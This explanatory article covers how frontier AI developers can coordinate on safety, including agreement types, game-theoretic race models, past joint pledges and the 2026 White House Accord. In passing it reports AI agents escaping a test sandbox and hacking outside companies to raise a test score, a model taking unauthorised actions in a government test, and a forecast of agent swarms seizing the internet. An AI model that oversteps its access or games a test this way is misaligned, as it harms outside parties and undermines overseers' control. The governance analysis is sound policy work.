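# Coordination and cooperation agreements among frontier AI developers

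## Who the developers are and what an agreement between them can be

In coordination and cooperation agreements among frontier AI developers, companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems take on duties toward one another, usually for the sake of safety. Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors, and many of their leaders say that this competition makes each company less careful. The problem is usually called a race, in which a developer gives up safety work, or the time for it, to keep up with its rivals or stay ahead of them. Proposed remedies range from sharing information about accidents to abandoning one's own project and helping a competitor finish.

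In December 2026 the American frontier developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok and is led by Elon Musk. The leading Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that such models are closing the gap with the American ones. The American developers are already close to one another, "rarely more than a few months apart" according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Money intensifies their rivalry. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI put off its own listing, saying it had too much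 safety work to do first.

### What safety work costs, and who bears the harm

The main sacrifice is time. Amodei disclosed in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. A developer's lead is the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's current capability. A company that is three months ahead and waits six weeks while nobody else waits loses nearly half its lead. The six-week figure is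 Amodei's own, and Anthropic gets some of the benefit of the delay whatever its rivals do, since any company has reasons to guard its most valuable property.

Safety work also takes people and computing power. Chips that run safety tests or monitor models in use are not available to train the next model or serve paying customers. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that window. Each of these measures interferes with someone's research. If a release is delayed as a result, customers may move to a competitor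 with a better model.

A developer pays for such precautions itself, but neglecting them can harm anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Neither company had any say in how OpenAI secured its tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei is an interested party and concedes that the July break-in did minimal economic damage, but a developer's neglect can harm outsiders even if the forecast is wrong. Rival developers also have a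 stake in each other's precautions, because angry legislators are unlikely to restrict only the company that had the accident.

### How strongly different arrangements bind

An agreement is an exchange of commitments. At least two developers each undertake to do something, or to refrain from it; each knows of the others' undertakings; and each relies on them, at least in part, in making its own. It needs no signature and no document. A rough test is to imagine that one developer goes back on its word and to ask whether another could fairly complain, "You promised us." (Antitrust law has its own test, which matters a great deal and can give a different answer.)

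Several things look like agreements but fail this test. The loosest is parallel conduct, in which companies do the same thing at about the same time without having promised it to anyone. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government test. Each company's own incidents could explain its pause, but some in the industry credited both pauses to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. Even if they are right, the pauses were not an agreement, because either company could have resumed training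 the next day without breaking a promise to the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

A unilateral policy is firmer because the developer announces in advance what it will do, but the same developer can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once committed the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with more flexible responses. It had made no promise to its rivals, so they could not hold it to the pledge. One executive told Semafor that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic went further in the new policy, arguing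 in a passage quoted by Futurism that a lone pause could leave the world less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

In a joint pledge to a government, several developers make the same promise on the same occasion, but they make it to the state rather than to each other. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Its six signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, which mainly makes AI chips; no Chinese laboratory signed. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as morally binding, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The original text set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some. By the end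 of that month, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If Meta hired no auditor, the White House could complain of a broken promise, but Google could only criticise Meta, because the promise was not made to Google.

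A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, which makes it the most binding kind of agreement between private parties. Developers routinely sign contracts for chips, office space and cloud computing, but contracts may be least available to them for an agreement to slow down. Courts do not enforce agreements that break the law, and a pact between competitors to hold back their products is open to challenge as illegal.

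Unlike all of these, a law binds developers who never consented. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps in that direction as a unilateral policy. If Congress passed the same rules, Meta would have to follow them even if it disagreed. But a national law applies only within its own country, so American legislation would not govern how DeepSeek trains a model in China.

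From weakest to strongest, the forms line up roughly as follows.

| Form | To whom the developer has promised | What can follow if it changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel conduct | Nobody | Nothing |
| Unilateral policy | The public at large | Embarrassment; the developer may rewrite the policy |
| Informal agreement | The other developers | The others may stop keeping their side |
| Joint pledge to a government | The government | Official displeasure, perhaps legislation |
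| Contract | The other parties to it | A lawsuit for damages or a court order |
| Law | Nobody; the duty needs no promise | Penalties or a court order |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. A developer may have more to fear from a rival that can retaliate within weeks than from a government that has lost interest in a pledge the developer signed. A vague law may also constrain a developer less than a precise policy that journalists and employees watch closely.

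### What the parties can agree to do

What developers agree to do is separate from how binding the agreement is. They could share accident reports, or do almost anything else they might promise, under an informal understanding or a statute.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of cooperation. One company tells the others about a security flaw, an attempted theft or a model that misbehaved in testing, and they check their own systems. Sharing research is more demanding, and can involve exchanging methods for making models safer or running joint experiments. Neither always requires an agreement, since a developer can publish what it knows. Amodei's hope for what he calls a "race to the top" depends partly on such publication. In his account, rivals copy safety techniques once they are public, and job candidates favor the companies that use them. An agreement lets developers also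 share what they would not publish, such as the details of an unrepaired weakness.

With common standards, developers accept the same minimum, such as the same tests before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A shared minimum removes the advantage of skipping a test if every developer runs it, and third-party evaluation can check whether they do. In third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the company tests its models or inspects its practices and reports what it finds. Amodei favours embedded evaluators with continuing, employee-like access. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, badges and company laptops,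 and would look at how a company trains its models as well as at the finished product. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

Limits on speed are harder for companies to accept because they restrict what the companies compete on. The mild form is pacing, which slows capability improvements without halting development. Much of the current interest in pacing comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Some writers reserve the term for the end point, where a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. A rule against only that end point would not affect current practice, even though Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026.

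An Anthropic experiment shows how a speed limit might work. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Suppose each generation of models helps build the next and a full cycle takes 140 days. A 14-day wait then lengthens the cycle by a tenth. If self-improvement shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it. A fixed wait therefore slows development proportionally more when progress is faster, which is when its supporters most want to slow it. This assumes the company does not fill the wait with other work that speeds up the next model. The wait is currently a unilateral policy, but it would become the content of an agreement if OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised the same in return.

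Two further kinds of agreement deal with how the race ends. In the first, developers agree to share profits, for example through a windfall arrangement, in which they commit in advance to distribute extreme gains from AI. This costs them little today and perhaps a fortune later, and is meant to make losing less frightening. In the second, a merge-and-assist clause, a developer promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to advanced AI and to help it instead. This is the most demanding kind of agreement, because a developer that keeps the promise gives up its own attempt to win.

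### A hard case

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his proposal to pace frontier AI development. Within nine hours, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's chair Demis Hassabis, and Musk had publicly endorsed it. They signed nothing, so it is unclear whether they had made an agreement.

There was clearly no contract, law or joint pledge to a government. There was no parallel conduct yet either, because four people had said similar things but no company had slowed down as a result. Anthropic adopted a unilateral policy on one point, committing to embedded evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Both promises are specific enough that a breach would be recognizable, but Anthropic's did not depend on OpenAI's.

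The case for an agreement is weaker on speed. The replies quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) set no rate or date, and Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through". Berkowitz doubted whether the four meant the same thing by "slow". If one of the companies had later trained faster, its rivals could have accused it of hypocrisy but not of breaking a specific term. Amodei's essay also treats coordination between companies as a later step, parts of which would need government support. By the plain definition, then, the endorsements were a shared statement of direction and fell short of an agreement to slow down.

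Still, each leader spoke knowing what the earlier ones had said, and rivals can reach an understanding in public as well as in private. They were also talking in private. Days later, an OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That suggests some cooperation, though not necessarily an understanding about pace.

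Four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots argue, in a lawsuit filed on 18 September in a federal court in California, that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by its own decision. Their case therefore depends on whether the events of 12 September amounted to an agreement rather than unilateral policies. A court would decide this using antitrust law's test for an agreement, and the question remains open.

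## Why rival developers race and why safety agreements break down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard when both sides say they want it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard answers, which call for different remedies.

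### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and restraint, which here means doing the safety work and accepting the delay. The table gives one developer's payoffs in points, which stand for everything it cares about, including profit, reputation and survival. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3 | 0 |
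| **Developer races** | 5 | 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because even a developer that is certain its rival will keep its promise gains 2 points by breaking its own. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would solve it, if someone could impose one.

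### How repetition can sustain restraint

Real developers choose repeatedly whether to race or hold back, because they release models every few months. In each round, a developer can punish a rival for racing in the previous one. The harshest such strategy is the grim trigger, in which a developer holds back until its rival races, then races in every later round.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. It is the weight a developer gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. A developer that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). After multiplying both by 1 − δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good if

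3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the cheater's prize and the punishment payoff. If the cheater's prize rises from 5 to 20, the condition becomes δ ≥ 17/19, or about 0.89. If the prize stays at 5 but cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ²) + δ², so δ must be at least √0.5, or about 0.71. With both changes, δ must be at least about 0.95.

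For a perfectly patient developer, δ is just the chance that there will be another round. If an agreement needs a δ of at least 0.5, it survives even when the race is as likely as not to end after each round. If it needs 0.89, the chance of the race ending after each round can be no more than about one in ten, and if it needs 0.95, about one in twenty. A belief that AI will soon improve itself therefore strains an agreement in three ways. The prize looks bigger, the important progress happens inside the company where rivals cannot see it, and the current round is more likely to be the last that matters. If everyone knows which round is last, cooperation breaks down entirely. Both developers race in the last round because no punishment can follow. The round before it then has no future cooperation to protect, so they race in that round too, and so on back to the start.

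### The stag hunt

The prize of 5 assumes that a lone racer survives. If cutting corners can cause a disaster that ruins the winner too, racing alone is worth less, say 2. A developer then does best by showing restraint if its rival does (3 against 2) and by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. The problem is trust, because neither developer gains by racing if it can rely on its rival to show restraint.

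How much a developer needs to trust its rival depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, if the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. If restraining alone brings a loss of 3 instead of 0, p has to be above 0.8. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of p. A credible announcement or a reassuring inspection can therefore be enough to secure restraint in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties.

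Which game a developer is in depends on what it believes about the danger. If the prize is still 5 and racing alone leads with probability q to a disaster worth 0 to the developer, then racing alone is worth 5(1 − q). That is less than the 3 for mutual restraint if q is above 40 percent. With a prize of 20, q would have to be above 85 percent. With a prize of 5 and disaster counted as a loss of 5, q would only have to be above 20 percent. So a company can agree with a rival about the probability of disaster and still be in a different game, because it expects a larger prize or thinks its own engineers are more careful than everyone else's.

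When developers disagree about q, one developer with a low estimate is enough to prevent mutual restraint. A developer that puts q at 10 percent values racing alone at 4.5 and will race whatever the other does. A second developer that puts q at 60 percent would prefer mutual restraint, but if it expects the first to race, it will race too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0.

The public evidence does not settle whether frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A company that slows alone loses in both games, but only in a prisoner's dilemma would it still race if it were sure the others would not. In July 2026 Axios called the developers' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because any lab that slows alone risks defeat, and *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees, described "intense competitive pressure". Both observations also fit a stag hunt. Hassabis's answer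 at Davos, taken at face value, fits a stag hunt, but few executives would say anything else in public.

### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used this kind of calculation to identify five factors that favour cooperation. Each factor corresponds to one of the numbers above.

| Factor | Change in the game | Something that could cause it |
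|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher chance that the rival restrains | Openness about intentions and conduct |
| Shared upside | More than 3 for joint restraint | Customers who pay extra for safe products |
| Low exposure | More than 0 for restraining alone | Less hostility between the companies |
| Low advantage | Less than 5 for racing alone | Liability for harm from rushed systems |
| Shared downside | Less than 1 for joint racing | Fines for every careless developer |

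Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize those companies for their failures. They expect such pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can barely judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

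Trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves. A company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, while a single suspicious act can start a cycle of distrust. Some forgiveness is therefore useful, because under a grim trigger one false alarm permanently ends a good agreement. Askell and colleagues concede that their analysis is too simple here, because it allows only two choices, cooperate and defect. Companies can invest more or less in safety, and a vaguely worded agreement doesn't define violations clearly enough for the others to punish them. The four leaders who endorsed slowing down in September 2026 without defining "slow" had this problem.

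The paper also assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first. That may be wrong, since companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A smaller advantage would give developers less reason to race and less need for an agreement.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The payoffs so far are made up, and the choice is all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up and works out the danger from those choices. Much of the later work builds on this model, which has four steps.

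1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so safety costs speed one for one.
3. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
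4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. It is easiest to see when all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − 0.3, which gives it about an s − 0.3 chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the second team an expected value of s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The two options are equal when s = 0.3/e, the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. This is 0.3 at full enmity (e = 1), which means a 70 percent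 chance of disaster, and 0.6 at enmity 0.5, which lowers the chance to 40 percent.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. These are the chances of disaster from the model's formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
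| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity never increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to profit sharing. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

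Surprisingly, teams in the model can take more risks when they know more about capabilities. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' cannot tell whether cutting a corner on safety would change the outcome, so it is reluctant to accept the added risk. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones cut corners, and once they know everyone's, a leader with a close rival does too. Making capabilities public does not always produce the highest risk, however. With two teams, and μ and e both at 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent.

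These percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the race. Teams choose once and cannot respond to each other over time, sign agreements or punish anyone. They all feel the same enmity toward each other, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The safest case is complete ignorance, which is not possible for companies that can test each other's products on the day of release. The results on enmity and close races are more useful, but the size of those effects depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

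*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which luck helps determine the winner. The paper is about states, but the same structure applies to AI developers. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. With a performance lead of 0.1, a competitor wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, above roughly m = 6 in the case plotted. Below that, openness mainly lets competitors with very different capabilities discover the gap and compete less.

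Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the path was much clearer, and the American programme put speed ahead of safety calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the losers' carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each competitor's precautions then partly benefit the others, and each free-rides on the others' precautions. AI looks like that kind of race, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, long before any developer had won.

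A developer's willingness to take risks also depends on its position in the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard far behind has little reason to gamble, while a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will cut corners to get ahead. They also describe risk compensation, in which making a technology somewhat safer can tempt competitors to deploy a more dangerous version, cancelling part of the safety gain or even reversing it. Shared safety research could backfire in this way if developers respond to the added safety by moving faster. *The IAEA Solution*, however, finds that a laggard can sometimes agree to stay out of one technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in others, and that such a pact can hold without an enforcer.

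### Models and experiments of 2026

In the newest models, developers can observe and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop permanently, and only further advances are dangerous. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and knows the other is rational, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, it can be rational for both never to stop, which makes disaster certain.

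Fudenberg and Koh also vary trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is not the type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or keep racing until disaster. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate trust, because each firm loses little by waiting and so prefers to let the other stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

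In the second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed.

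- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain lasting joint pacing. Racing pays them better even if both do it.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. This is again a stag hunt, here derived from profits and risk. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a firm can keep its internal progress secret until it releases a product and the delay is long enough, because the head start from cheating then outweighs the harm from the race that follows discovery. This matters for companies that use their best models internally before selling them.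 Firms keep pacing regardless of the delay only when the hazard is above the upper threshold.

Both models have only two firms, which agree on how large the danger is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three, with numbers taken largely from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing firms take 18 months to get there, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Requiring every firm to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance from 75 percent to only 54 percent.

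Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent, and uses the model to explain what would make labs go that fast. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3 percentage points. If a lab were merely impatient and counted only its own share of the harm, it would refuse that month only if the reduction were less than 0.75 points. The commercial prize for arriving first must account for the rest. Removing that prize before anything else closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk, or 69 percent if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit anyone's speed.

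There is little evidence from human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that paired more than 300 participants in a game lasting at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

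Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. These patterns need to be replicated, because they come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The game also leaves out the shared disaster at the centre of the AI debate, since the setback hit only the player who took the risk. Still, if company leaders react in the same way, one visible breach could quickly lead to others, and warnings about danger alone may do little to stop them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models in the same game and in versions with more than two companies, and reports that frontier models play more extreme strategies than people do.

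### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also promote safety. His November 2026 essay gives the fullest account of this "race to the top", which can be laid out as five premises.

1. The danger from AI is not fixed. It depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.
2. A sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so practices across the whole industry matter.
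3. A company that builds carefully can invent safety methods and show that responsible practices are workable.
4. Rivals will copy them, because the methods are public and because recruits, customers and the media reward companies that use them.
5. The good done by this copying outweighs the harm done by adding another strong competitor to the race.

If all five hold, the industry is safer with Anthropic in it than without it. In the payoff table, the strategy raises the payoff for restraining alone, because the careful company gains staff and customers it would otherwise have lost.

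Amodei gives an example from hiring for the fourth premise. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to candidates.

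The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but "also accelerates the field". He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy overall. He is judging his own company, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, the safety gains do not justify the acceleration. Amodei also grants that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. The dispute then depends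 on how much influence a company would lose by following closely, and how much the field would slow if it did.

Leading by example is likely to work best for practices that are visible and require little sacrifice relative to the goodwill they earn, such as publishing a safety method or a more open risk report. It is less likely to work for a long delay to a new model, because rivals can use the time to catch up. Amodei no longer relies on example alone to control the speed of development, which is why he has called for federal speed limits.

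## Joint public pledges since 2016 and how well they were kept

The earliest joint pledges committed companies to almost nothing specific. Later pledges added thresholds, audits and dates, but none limits how fast companies develop AI or includes its own penalty for breaking it.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft; others later | Study AI's effects and develop good practice | None |
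| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Eight duties on testing, security and openness | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | February 2025 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Four layers of control and audit | None at first; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

### From general principles to thresholds

The Partnership on AI, announced in September 2016, is a non-profit organisation where companies, universities and campaign groups study the effects of AI and write guidance. Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017. Members endorsed eight tenets, such as trying to make AI benefit as many people as possible. The tenets are so general that it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a member had broken one. The Partnership has since published more practical advice, including a 2023 guide to releasing large models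 safely, but members don't have to follow it. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of its member companies. This is one dissatisfied member's judgement, so it is weak evidence of how well companies kept the tenets.

The 2023 commitments were more concrete. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

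- have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangers before release, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
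- research harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues replaced them, but set no deadlines for meeting them.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not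 to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

As written, that last clause is the most demanding promise in the four pledges, because it could end a project worth billions of dollars. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached one, and can revise its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

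*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started thinking about the newest pledge during a White House state dinner. He then drafted it, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). President Trump and the six companies, including Meta, signed it the following week, on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

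The text is short, about a page plus signatures. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and it requires four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123 set out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
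2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model in a test environment finds a route to the open internet. The first layer should detect the attempt and block it. The second should already have checked that the detector works, and should make sure that engineers close the route. The auditor should test both layers independently, and the directors should hear about the incident even if managers would rather they did not. A New York Times report from the day of the signing supports this last step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted the newspaper's report that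 OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected the accord's wording on unintended access to similar disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

All four layers report to the company's own board. None of them requires the auditor to publish its findings or send them to the government or to rivals. The only duty that requires the other five companies is the promise to meet regularly and update safety standards as models improve.

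The Accord is not legally binding, but its signatories conceded that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and promised to carry them out whether or not that happens. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

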